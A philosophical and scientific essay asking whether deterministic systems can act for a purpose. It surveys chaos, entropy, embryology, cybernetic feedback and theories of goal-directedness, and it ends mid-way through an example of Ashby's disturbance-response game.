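# Goal-directed behaviour and determinism: can a deterministic system act for a purpose?

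## What is the puzzle, and what do "determined", "random" and "goal-directed" mean?

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of a system at one time, together with its laws, allows exactly one future. Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends to reach a certain end state from different starting points and despite disturbances, as when a cat goes round a chair to reach its bowl. Philosophers and scientists have disagreed since antiquity about whether the two are compatible. Some hold that nothing in a deterministic world could act for a purpose. Others hold that acting for a purpose does not require indeterminism, and some of them add that indeterminism would not help.

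The puzzle comes from three intuitions that pull against each other. Take a woman who wants to catch the last train. Anyone who knows this, and knows where the station is, can foretell most of her next ten minutes, including that she will walk round a van parked across the pavement. Her goal seems to fix what she does, and the more single-mindedly she pursues it, the more determined she looks. Now let the toss of a coin settle each of her steps instead. Her path becomes hard to foretell, but she no longer seems to be going anywhere, so randomness appears to abolish the agent. Yet many people also expect agency to need some freedom from determination. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, bring this out with a lion that tries to catch a gazelle. The word "tries" fits because the lion often fails, and in a perfectly deterministic world there would seem to be no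 trying, only outcomes that had to come. (They go on to reject that inference.)

The debate goes back to ancient Greece. The atomist Democritus pictured a world of matter and void in which each material event leads to the next by blind necessity, while Empedocles gave randomness a large role. Aristotle rejected both views because neither left room for purposes, and he thought anyone could see that change in nature heads towards ends, though it sometimes fails to reach them. No one in his day had stated determinism outright, though the Stoics later did. According to Babcock and McShea, the atomists' materialism only implied it. The Epicureans adopted atomism but disliked this implication, so Epicurus and his follower Lucretius added a "swerve", a departure of matter from its necessary course, which they hoped would make free will possible. People still try to account for agency by appealing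 to non-determinism.

### Determinism and predictability

The definition of determinism requires a complete state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. The starlight entered the solar system only a day before, so the complete state of the solar system a month earlier would not have determined her decision. For a part of the world, such as an animal or a computer, determinism therefore has to mean that its present state and whatever reaches it from outside together allow only one next state.

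Fatalism is the belief that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Determinism does not imply this. In a deterministic world, the woman may catch her train because she hurried.

Predictability is how well a particular observer, with the information they have, can work out in advance what a system will do. Pierre-Simon Laplace conflated determinism with predictability when he imagined an intelligence that knows every force and position in nature and is uncertain of nothing. Karl Popper went further and defined determinism in terms of predictability. Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, call this a confusion, because determinism concerns how nature behaves, while predictability concerns what people can compute.

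A double pendulum, one rigid pendulum hanging from the end of another, is deterministic but can be hard to predict. Its two angles and two speeds at any moment, together with Newton's laws, determine all its later motion. Over a wide range of energies it is also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. In a simulation from *Using Machine Learning and Neural Networks to Analyze and Predict Chaos* (2025), two double pendulums started a tenth of a degree apart, and the gap grew by about 0.83 per cent at each time step. At that rate it doubles roughly every 84 steps, and the ten-second run had 5,000 steps, so the two motions soon became very different.

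If δ₀ is the error in measuring the start, the error after time t is about δ₀e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is a property of the system. An observer who can tolerate an error of Δ can therefore predict only up to a time of about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). Because this time grows only logarithmically as δ₀ shrinks, measuring the start much more precisely extends the prediction only slightly. Caprara and Vulpiani illustrate this with a very simple chaotic rule, which doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. Every step doubles the error. Someone who knows the starting number to one part in a million has lost track of it after about 20 steps, and someone who measures a thousand times more finely gets only about ten steps more.

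A chaotic system may still be predictable in some respects. One arm of a double pendulum occasionally swings over the top, at moments that look haphazard. In *Flip rate prediction in the double pendulum*, Haham and Kol (2026) predicted how often this should happen on average without following any single motion. They calculated how much of the whole range of possible states crosses a dividing line per unit of time. Their prediction agreed to within 1 per cent with simulations averaged over many starting points.

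Similarly, an ordinary observer can't predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in a million tosses the share of heads will almost certainly lie between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent. The tosses may be determined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery on coin-flipping, in which the same start, precisely controlled and shielded from interference, gave the same result. But if each toss really could go either way, the world would not be deterministic, and the average would be just as predictable. So how easy a system is to predict is no evidence of whether its future is fixed or open.

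### Non-determinism, chance and random behaviour

A system is non-deterministic if its state and the laws allow more than one continuation. Whether they do can depend on the level of description. On an idealised billiard table, with no friction and a round obstacle in the middle, the ball's position and velocity allow only one path under Newton's mechanics. But if we record every thirty seconds only which quarter of the table the ball is in, the same quarter will sometimes be followed by one quarter and sometimes by another, and the record will look highly random. If we instead record ten times a second which two-centimetre square the ball is in, the motion will look orderly again. The table is non-deterministic at the level of quarters and deterministic at the level of positions and velocities, without contradiction.

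Chance is the special case in which the fundamental physical laws fix only probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* gives as the best candidates radioactive decay and certain quantum measurements, such as one that gives either of two results with probability one half, whatever else is true of the particle beforehand. Physicists have not settled whether even these involve chance, because some Bohmian versions of quantum theory are deterministic. Chance is a feature of the process rather than the result. A coin placed heads up on a table shows the same face as one that landed heads in a toss.

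Behaviour is random, in the sense that matters for agency, if it is statistically independent of the situation and of any goal, whatever its physical source. Knowing where a randomly moving animal is, what is near it and what it needs would not help predict its next move. Others define randomness differently. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, treats it as a special kind of unpredictability. The philosopher Thomas Icard describes a mathematical tradition in which an object is random to the extent that it has no short description, and he points out that a chance process can produce an orderly object and that a disorderly object can arise without chance. Independence is more useful here because a system's goal, if it has one, should show up as a connection between what the system does and its circumstances.

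A pseudo-random number generator produces random-looking output without using chance. It applies a fixed rule that turns each number into the next, starting from a number called the seed. A toy version multiplies by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and then 7 again. Every number from 0 to 15 appears once per cycle in no obvious order, though odd and even numbers alternate. Generators in practical use have much longer cycles and patterns that are much harder to detect, but the same seed still always gives the same output.

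The Champernowne sequence, made by writing out the whole numbers in binary one after another, is an even starker example. In the long run, every string of digits appears in it as often as any other string of the same length, yet a person who knows the rule can work out the digit at any place. An animal or a program that picked its moves with a good pseudorandom number generator, from a seed unrelated to its surroundings, would behave randomly and still be deterministic.

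### Measuring uncertainty

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, the uncertainty that one well-chosen yes-or-no question removes. A fair four-sided die has 2 bits, since it takes two such questions to identify the face. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none, because only one outcome can occur.

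The same measure applies to a policy, a rule that gives an action or the probabilities of several actions for each situation. If the woman on her way to the train always turns left at the corner, her policy there has zero entropy. If she threw a four-sided die to choose between north, south, east and west, its entropy would be 2 bits.

A deterministic rule can produce positive entropy, so positive entropy does not show that chance is at work. Someone who knows the toy generator's rule but not its seed, and thinks all sixteen seeds equally likely, has 4 bits of uncertainty about the first number; after seeing it, they can work out all the rest. Under the doubling rule, by contrast, each step reveals one more binary digit of the starting number, so an observer with instruments of finite precision faces one new bit per step, as with a fair coin. Caprara and Vulpiani insist that this rate is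 objective, since it is the same at any finite precision of measurement.

### What makes behaviour goal-directed

Goals are harder to define than bits, and researchers usually look for a pattern in behaviour. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in picking out two features, persistence (returning to a course after being knocked off it) and plasticity (finding the course from many different starting points). Their favourite example is the dung beetle, which shapes a piece of dung into a ball and rolls it away from the pile in a straight line before other beetles can steal it.

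In *The Dung Beetle Dance*, Baird, Byrne and colleagues (2012) tested what happens when something disturbs a beetle as it rolls its ball. The beetle sometimes "dances", which means it climbs onto the ball and turns on the spot. When 22 beetles rolled through a tunnel into a locked door, all 22 danced within seconds, but only one did when the door swung open freely. After dancing, the beetles kept rolling straight at the locked door, so they were evidently not dancing to find a way round it. The researchers also turned the tunnel 180 degrees with the beetle inside. Of 40 beetles, 19 danced, and 18 of those then changed direction. When a black cover hid the sky, 3 of 21 danced and none changed direction.

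The researchers hypothesise that the beetle stores a compass reading from the sky and uses the dance to recover it. The results fit this well, though about half of the beetles in the open tunnel did not dance after the turn, and nearly all of these kept going the wrong way. Persistence is a tendency that comes in degrees. The behaviour is also plastic, because a beetle gets away from the pile whichever side it starts from. When small cardboard hats blocked their view of the sky, beetles rolled around aimlessly, National Geographic reported.

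Neither feature requires a wish or a plan, and the definition doesn't specify what produces them. One mechanism is negative feedback, in which a system uses the gap between its present state and the goal to reduce that gap. The definition is broad, and Babcock and McShea accept that even a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, if only minimally.

### Pursuing a goal, acting, and being to blame

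People often confuse three questions about whether a deterministic system can be goal-directed, whether it can be an agent, and whether it can be morally responsible. Responsibility needs separate treatment because a beetle that steals another's ball pursues a goal, and may well be an agent, but nobody thinks it deserves punishment. The puzzle about the train concerns goal-directedness and agency, so desert and fairness matter to it only where an argument about agency depends on them.

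A system can also be goal-directed without being an agent. An agent is a system that acts, rather than one to which things merely happen, though what acting requires is disputed. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers who both move steadily away from the shore, one because a rip current is dragging her out and the other because she wants to escape some noisy children. On their account, both movements are goal-directed, but only the second is an action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have mostly started from deliberate human action, which makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency.

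The swimmers differ partly in control. Babcock and McShea, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, say that A controls B to the extent that changes in A are reliably reflected in B. Something can determine an outcome without controlling it. In a deterministic world, the movements of a gambler's hand determine how the dice fall, but the gambler has no control over the number, because wanting a six instead of a two makes no reliable difference to what comes up. Compatibilists about agency, who think that acting for a purpose is possible in a deterministic world, can say that this kind of control is what an agent needs. Agency incompatibilists reply that it is not enough, and that if only one future is possible, nothing acts, not even the woman running for her train.

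## Can a deterministic mechanism pursue a goal?

The German biologist Hans Driesch believed that his experiments on sea urchins proved that no machine could do what a growing embryo does. He began them in 1891 to try to confirm a result of Wilhelm Roux's. Roux had killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell had grown into half an embryo. He concluded that each cell already had its own part to form.

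Driesch thought that separating the cells would be a cleaner test than killing one. *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development* describes how he put about a hundred two-celled embryos in a little sea water and shook the tube for five minutes, which freed only about ten cells at a time. He collected about fifty, and thirty of them survived the early divisions. They divided as half of a normal embryo would, so he expected half-larvae, but he got whole larvae that were smaller than usual.

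Other disturbances made equally little difference. Driesch pressed embryos between glass plates, so that their cells lay in a flat sheet beside cells they would not normally touch, and normal larvae still developed. He also took older embryos of about a thousand cells and cut them in two along their main axis, and each half could form a whole larva.

Driesch used "machine" to mean any specific arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a specific result. He reasoned that if a piece of an embryo can form a whole larva, it must contain the complete machine. So must another piece that overlaps almost all of it, and so must many smaller pieces. Each bit of the embryo would then have to serve as every part, in one machine or another. Driesch found this absurd, because a machine with a definite layout does not keep working when someone removes or rearranges its parts at will. He concluded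 that development is directed by something non-mechanical, which he called "entelechy", a word he took from Aristotle. He claimed that physical causes alone could not lead from such different beginnings to the same end. He did not attribute the result to chance, because the larvae formed too reliably.

### Many beginnings, one end

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, agreed with Driesch that a rigid machine follows a fixed path, so that a change at the start changes the result. But he denied that all physical systems are rigid machines. A living thing is an open system, meaning that material constantly enters and leaves it. Open systems can reach the same final state from different initial states and by different routes, which he called equifinality.

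His simplest example is a vessel that receives a substance at a constant rate E and loses it by a reaction at a rate proportional to the amount Q already there. The amount then changes at the rate E − kQ, where k is a constant. If it starts at Q₀, the amount at time t is

Q(t) = E/k + (Q₀ − E/k)e^(−kt).

The last term shrinks towards zero, so Q approaches E/k whatever Q₀ was. If 10 units flow in each minute and k is 0.5 per minute, the final amount is 20 units. A vessel that starts empty holds about 12.6 units after two minutes and 19.9 after ten, while one that starts with 50 units holds about 31 and 20.2 at the same times.

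A closed system can't reach the same final state from every starting state. If nothing enters or leaves a flask, its total mass never changes, so a flask that starts with 50 grams in it can't end in the same state as one that starts with 20. Von Bertalanffy proved the general point by the same reasoning. A closed system conserves some total, so different starting totals must produce different final states.

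The open vessel is fully deterministic, because the formula gives exactly one value of Q for each starting state and time. Determinism means that each starting state has only one future, but different starting states can still lead to the same end state, at least when the description covers only the vessel and not everything that has flowed out of it. Driesch's argument depended on wrongly assuming that a process with only one possible course from each start can reach its end from only one start.

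A larva is more than a quantity in a vessel, and von Bertalanffy admitted that general principles do not explain particular cases. Driesch had considered whether chemical influences spreading from fixed points could lay out an embryo, but he objected that they would never give a small larva the right proportions. A simple scheme does give the right proportions, however. Suppose that a row of cells keeps the concentration of some substance at 1 at one end and 0 at the other, and that the concentration falls evenly in between. Every cell follows the same rule, forming one tissue if the concentration is above two-thirds, another if it is below one-third, and a third kind otherwise. If the row is cut in half and the shorter row re-establishes the values 1 and 0 at its ends, each tissue again takes up a third of the length.

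The biologist Lewis Wolpert later proposed an answer of this kind to Driesch's problem and called it positional information. In this scheme every cell carries the complete set of instructions, an idea Driesch thought absurd. Similarly, nearly every cell in a real embryo has a full copy of the organism's DNA.

### Control by the margin of error

Von Bertalanffy allowed feedback as the one exception to the rigidity of machines. Engineers had long used it. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, a barber in Alexandria called Ktesibios built a water clock in the third century BC that kept the level in its tank constant, much as the float in a modern toilet tank does. In 1788 James Watt invented a governor for steam engines. Two metal balls spun round a shaft, and when the engine ran too fast they flew outwards and closed the steam valve. When the engine slowed,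 the balls dropped and the valve opened again.

Work during the Second World War led from such devices to a theory of purpose. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering reports in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. He and Bigelow then joined the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to write *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a seven-page essay that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

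The essay defines behaviour as any change in a thing's relation to its surroundings that an outside observer can detect. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The essay therefore counts a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful, but not a clock or a roulette wheel.

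They then divided purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal guide it while it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog could reach the snake's muscles in time to correct the strike, so they classed it as purposeful but without feedback. An amoeba following a source uses feedback. So does a cat chasing a mouse, but the cat also predicts, because it runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the motion of both the stone and the target.

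Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with negative feedback, in which the margin of error, the gap remaining between a thing and its goal, controls what the thing does. Because that gap exists in the present, their definition removed an old objection from critics who had understood teleology to mean that a future event causes a present one. When a cat chases a mouse, light from the mouse reaches the cat's eye, the cat's legs move, and the light changes. Causes run in a circle from the cat to its surroundings and back, but each comes before its effect, so the mouse's capture at noon does not cause the cat's movement at 11:59.

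"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" therefore states that teleology "is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology", and that systems of both kinds are deterministic wherever determinism applies. The paper gives no argument for this beyond its definition of teleology, and it sets aside any discussion of causality and determinism as outside its scope. But the claim does follow from the definition, because the present error can affect the next movement whether or not the present state allows more than one next movement.

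### A feedback loop in numbers

The word "cybernetics" comes from the Greek for steersmanship, and steering makes a good example. Suppose a boat is 8 degrees off course and its steering gear repeatedly turns it back by k times the error, where k is a number chosen by whoever built the gear. After each correction, the new error is the old one multiplied by (1 − k). A negative error means the boat now points to the other side of its course.

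| Strength of correction, k | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | no correction |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | steady approach |
| 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | approach with overshooting |
| 2 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 | endless swinging |
| 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 | growing swings |

The error shrinks towards zero whenever k lies between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5, the boat would also recover from an initial error of 40 degrees on the other side, which is plasticity. If a gust added 6 degrees when the error was down to 1, the error would fall from 7 to 3.5 and then 1.75, which is persistence. But a steady current that pushes the boat 1 degree off course at every step leaves a lasting error of 2 degrees, because at that point the correction only cancels the push.

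With k = 2.5, every correction is in the right direction but far too large, so the boat ends up further from its course each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine with this fault, which chases a moving light and overshoots it by more on each turn. They compared it with a patient whose cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is diseased. The patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested, based on this likeness and not on an experiment, that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

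Every row of the table is equally deterministic, since the starting error and k determine all the later numbers. So determinism can't distinguish the boat that holds its course from the boat that doesn't. The patient's case also raises a difficulty, because he plainly has the goal of drinking even though his movements take him away from it.

### The homeostat and directive correlation

A loop with a fixed k works only as long as k suits the circumstances. In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that changed its own feedback when the feedback failed. It had four identical units, each containing a pivoted magnet whose position controlled a current that the unit sent to the other three and back to itself. A 25-position switch in each unit determined how strongly, and in which direction, the incoming currents moved the magnet. The four switches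 had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

The switches did not move while every magnet stayed near the middle of its range. If a magnet swung too far, its unit's switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnets settled. Ashby could reverse one of the connections, so that a correction became a push in the wrong direction. The magnets would then swing out of range, and the switches would step until they reached a combination that was stable with the new wiring. Ashby took many of the settings from a table of random numbers, but he wired them in beforehand, so the machine's state determined which setting came next. Driesch had said that no machine could remain itself if someone rearranged its parts at will. The homeostat could tolerate some rearrangement, but it did nothing as complex as growing a larva.

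Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) tried to say exactly what distinguishes a goal-directed success from a lucky one. Tugby (2024) notes in *The property of goal-directedness* that Sommerhoff used counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. A gun that automatically follows a target can illustrate this. The target may appear at a bearing of 10, 20 or 30 degrees, and only three of the nine combinations of target bearing and gun bearing produce a hit. If the gun would have turned to the target's bearing in each of the three cases, then gun and target are what Sommerhoff called directively correlated with respect to a hit. Both depend on an earlier event, the target's approach, and they vary together as a hit requires. A rusted gun stuck at 20 degrees may also hit a target at 20, but it would have missed one at 10 or 30.

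Only one of the three approaches happens. When we say what the gun would have done in the other two, we are comparing different starting conditions, and we can make that comparison with a deterministic theory as easily as with the steering table. The comparison does not require that the gun could have turned either way given everything that led up to the shot.

### Does the definition let in too much?

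The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the 1943 essay's definitions were very loose. If behaviour is any change in relation to the surroundings, then a perfectly still object is behaving when other things move round it. The essay also did not define "correlation", so Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. But almost any process ends with something in such a relationship. For example, a boulder that rolls down a hill and stops against a wall has reached a definite position with respect to the wall.

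Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or a set of sensors and controls was steering. The example is a fair answer to the charge that any object would count as purposeful, because the car corrects its course when the man dodges, and a boulder does not. It is less effective against someone who thinks that purposes require desires, since that person will answer that the driver wants the man dead but the sensors have no desires. It is also not enough to say that the machine gets its purpose only from its designer. Tugby cites another of Rosenblueth and Wiener's examples, a weapon whose mechanism directs it at innocent people although its designer did not intend this.

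Pendulums are harder to exclude than boulders. A pendulum with some friction comes to rest at its lowest point from any starting angle and returns there after a push, so it shows both plasticity and persistence. The 1943 classification would probably exclude it as passive, since its energy comes from whoever lifted the bob. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a bird may well soar towards something, so the source of a system's energy is a poor test of purpose.

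Ernest Nagel, who made persistence and plasticity the marks of goal-directedness, had a better test. He required the variables that compensate for one another to be independent, meaning that the laws of nature alone would allow any combination of their initial values. A pendulum's variables are not independent, because gravity and the bob's position determine the force pulling it back, so a bob that is far to the left always has such a force on it. Body temperature and muscle activity are independent in Nagel's sense. A person can be cold without shivering, for instance if a drug has paralysed the muscles, and can tense and relax those muscles rapidly on a hot day. Cold and shivering go together because the nervous system connects them.

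Determinism doesn't make this test impossible to pass. Nagel's independence concerns which combinations the general laws permit, so it can hold even if a particular body, with its nerves intact, must shiver in a given state of cold. A harder problem is that the result depends on which variables the investigator picks and which connections count as laws of nature. Some philosophers would rather give up the sharp boundary between goal-directed systems and others, as Babcock and McShea do with their example of a falling rock.

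### Goals that are never reached

The philosopher Israel Scheffler challenged behavioural definitions of purpose with the case of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse comes out. Tugby traces the debate that followed. If the last mouse left a month ago, there is no mouse for the cat to reach a correlation with or receive signals from, yet the cat is surely waiting for one. There is also the question of what makes the cat's goal a mouse rather than a bird, since its crouching is consistent with either.

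The obvious reply is a counterfactual test like Sommerhoff's, but it attributes too many goals. On this test, a crouching cat is after a mouse because, if one had appeared, the cat would have chased it and gone on chasing it round the furniture. Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, although it was not crouching there for cream.

The definition can also miss real goals. Suppose the cat's owner would have put down some salmon just as a mouse appeared. The cat would then have forgotten the mouse, so the counterfactual is false, even though the cat was waiting for a mouse. A defender can add that the cat's state of mind must stay the same for long enough to complete the hunt. But Tugby describes a bird of prey that always misses because its prey casts confusing shadows. The bird itself does not change, yet it never reaches its goal.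 Excluding such obstacles one by one would require an endless list, while excluding them in general would make the definition trivial, because it would mean only that the bird would catch its prey unless something prevented it.

Philosophers ran into the same trouble with dispositions, such as fragility. A wire can be live even if a safety device would cut the power the instant a conductor touched it, so being live can't simply mean that current would flow on contact. Tugby takes the parallel as a reason to consider whether goal-directedness, like fragility on some views, is a real property that explains the counterfactuals and can't be reduced to them. Another suggestion is that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. This fits the cat, but it is hard to see how it applies to very simple systems.

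These problems are serious for anyone who hopes to define purposes in purely behavioural terms, but they are much weaker evidence that purposes require indeterminism. A glass that nobody ever drops is fragile even if determinism is true. The arithmetic of feedback fully explains why the overshooting machine in the 1943 essay misses its target. Scheffler's cat would be just as puzzling if its brain contained a source of genuine chance.

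### Stricter conditions

A thermostat passes most of the tests so far, but many people feel that it should not. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for conditions that only real purposes meet. They first reject the idea that a goal is just an attractor, a state towards which a system tends from a range of starting points. On that view, whatever state a system ended in would have been its goal, so it could never fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. People also move on to something else once they have reached a goal, whereas a marble at the bottom of a bowl stays there.

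They propose conditions for the whole course of an action:

- **Initiation.** The goal must shape the behaviour from the start of the action. Someone who happens on a 50-euro note was not walking down the street to find it, but does bend down to pick it up.
- **Modulation.** The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances, or to change its method if an obstacle blocks the way.
- **Termination.** Success or failure must make a difference to what follows. After success the agent moves on. After failure it tries again with an adjustment, tries something else, or gives up and turns to another goal.

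The condition on termination excludes the most cases. A dart player who misses and corrects her aim is responding to failure, but a faulty washing machine that runs the same programme over and over is not. Barandiaran and Rama also think that a robot that halts at the end of its task may only have followed its instructions, in which case only an observer sees the result as success. On their account, it matters that goals form a network in which each serves others, and that the whole network maintains the agent's way of life. For example, a person who wants to feel at home at a party may look for ginger ale in the refrigerator, then in a shop, then in a café, and still need the right glass.

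Barandiaran and Rama apply this to a mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B in full view. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. The reach is still goal-directed, because it is part of an attempt to get the toy. Barandiaran and Rama attribute the error to a lack of coordination between a habit built up in the earlier trials and the goal it served. This gives them an answer to the cases of failure, but an observer has to infer the network of goals it relies on, which raises a similar question to that of how to tell which goal the cat has.

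Their conditions do not require that an agent in exactly the same state, meeting exactly the same obstacle, could have done something else. They model a goal as a valley in an elastic sheet, which guides a rolling ball and changes shape under its weight, and they remark that one could compute the attractor in a simulation. They also say that behaviour with no capacity for modulation is merely the effect of fixed earlier conditions, and they deny that teleology is a chain of mechanical causes. This language might suggest that purposes and determinism exclude each other, but they are contrasting purposeful behaviour with behaviour that ignores what happens along the way.

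On the behavioural definition, a deterministic mechanism can pursue a goal. The stricter conditions exclude thermostats because of how they work, not because they are deterministic. The presence of feedback alone is not enough to determine whether the torpedo, or even the cat, is also acting when it steers towards its target.

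## Why does pursuing a goal make an agent look more determined?

Feedback can make it easier to predict where a movement will end than what path it will take. If a boat's steering gear halves the error in its heading at each step, the boat ends up on course from any starting angle. Someone who knows how the gear works can predict this without knowing which way the boat was first pointing. If predictability counts against being an agent, then a system becomes less of an agent as it gets better at pursuing its goal.

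Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, presents this as a paradox. He wants a definition of agency that would help researchers study the safety of AI systems, and he starts from two that he finds in the literature. On one of them, an agent has to be unpredictable, so if a short formula describes what a thing does, it is not an agent. On the other, which he takes from the biologist Richard Watson, an agent is an optimiser that can accept short-term difficulties for the sake of a long-term goal. Kapelko then argues:

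1. An ideal optimiser always acts rationally and predictably.
2. Whatever is predictable is computable, and so loses its complexity.
3. Therefore the ideal agent loses its freedom.

Determinism does not appear in the argument, but the argument captures the intuition that the woman running for her train looks more determined the harder she runs. The argument depends on treating several different properties as one.

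### Predictable, determined, computable, simple

Behaviour can be predictable without being determined. Even if it were random which side of a parked van a woman passed on her way to the station, a friend who knew where she was going could predict that she would be on the train.

Computable behaviour can also be complex. Kapelko uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a list of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the list itself. Kapelko requires the complexity of an agent's life history to grow in proportion to time. But a program can print any finite list by containing it, so every finite life history is computable, however complex.

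A simple optimiser can also have a complex history. A thermostat switches on and off irregularly if the weather is irregular, and a full record of its switching may have no short description. That complexity comes from the weather, since one line of code can reproduce the record from the temperatures. A device that tosses coins would meet Kapelko's requirement even better, although it has no goal.

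Kapelko takes the demand for unpredictability from Azadi's *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025). Azadi argues that a system able to achieve arbitrary goals must be able to carry out any computation that a computer can. Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Azadi concludes that no general method can determine whether such an agent will ever reach its goal.

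This result would be compatible with determinism. Azadi's model agent is a deterministic machine with a set of internal states, a rule that gives the next state from the present state and input, and another rule that gives an action for each state. Anyone who knows the rules, the present state and the inputs can work out its next thousand actions by running it. Only open-ended questions about what it will ever do may have no general method of solution. The result also depends mostly on the assumption that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, which no animal can do.

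Azadi calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its result much faster than by running it. This idea is useful, but his formula for it requires the shortest program that produces the result from the input to be about as long as the number of steps in the process. A fixed rule that runs for a long time can't meet this requirement, because the rule is itself a short program for the result, even if the result takes a long time to compute.

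### Kapelko's own solution

Kapelko tries to escape the paradox by denying that an agent is just its "source code", such as its DNA or neural network. He identifies the agent with a "Continuous Representation" of its accumulated experience, and says that its history does not break up into Markov states. A Markov state is a description of the present that includes everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. He reasons that the agent's action would be predictable in any single Markov state. An observer who knows only what the agent optimises can't predict the agent's action, because that also requires the whole record of its experience.

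Knowing a goal is often not enough to predict an action. Two people who want to catch the same train may take different streets because one of them remembers some roadworks. But in a deterministic system, the past affects what happens now only through what it has left in the present, such as a memory. Consider a bird that alternates between two feeders. When it is in the middle of the garden, its position alone does not determine where it will fly next, but its position and its memory of the last visit together do. The two together are a Markov state, which means that an observer who knew both would not need the bird's history to predict its next flight.

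Kapelko explains why agents are hard to predict in practice, but he does not show that an ideal agent is uncomputable. Things that aren't agents can also depend on their history, as when a sheet of paper folds more easily along an old crease. He concedes that his definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

### A fixed end and a variable path

A better answer to the paradox is that a goal fixes where a system ends up but lets its movements vary with the circumstances. William James illustrated this with a comparison that appears in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they stay pressed against it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet if nothing stops him, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings' path is fixed and whether they reach the magnet depends on accidents,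 whereas with Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed". According to *Introduction to William James*, James treated pursuing future ends and choosing the means to them as the mark of a mind.

Someone who knows an agent's goal can therefore predict that the agent will pursue it without knowing how. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives the example "It will go after that rabbit somehow". The person making this prediction about a dog may have no idea whether the dog will jump the fence or crawl under it.

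Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, explains the same pattern in terms of feedback. He argues that a control system controls what it senses, not its output. Its output has to vary to cancel disturbances that would otherwise change what the system senses. When a car crosses a bridge in gusty wind, for example, the driver's hands move constantly to keep the car in its lane. A passenger who watches only the steering wheel sees erratic movements that mostly reflect the wind, but the car's steady position in the lane reveals what the driver is trying to do.

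Powers adds that the target is inside the person. In a typical experiment, a subject uses a lever to hold a pointer next to a mark on a screen. The subject could instead hold it a fixed distance from the mark, as a pilot might keep the artificial horizon above its centre line to lose height. The experimenter can't set this target, only ask the subject to adopt it. Powers calls such an internal target a purpose.

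### Ashby's game

Ashby, who built the homeostat, quantified the relation between varied responses and steady results. He imagined a game in which one player makes a move, representing a disturbance, and a second player sees it and responds. A table visible to both gives the outcome for each pair of moves, and the second player wants one particular outcome.

In a simple version, the disturbance d is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and the response r is also 0, 1, 2 or 3. The outcome is the remainder when d + r is divided by 4, and the responder's goal is 0. Three responders play as follows:

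- **The matching responder** answers 0 with 0, 1 with 3, 2 with 2 and 3 with 1. The sum is always 0 or 4, so the outcome is always 0.
- **The constant responder** always plays 0. The outcome is whatever the disturbance was.
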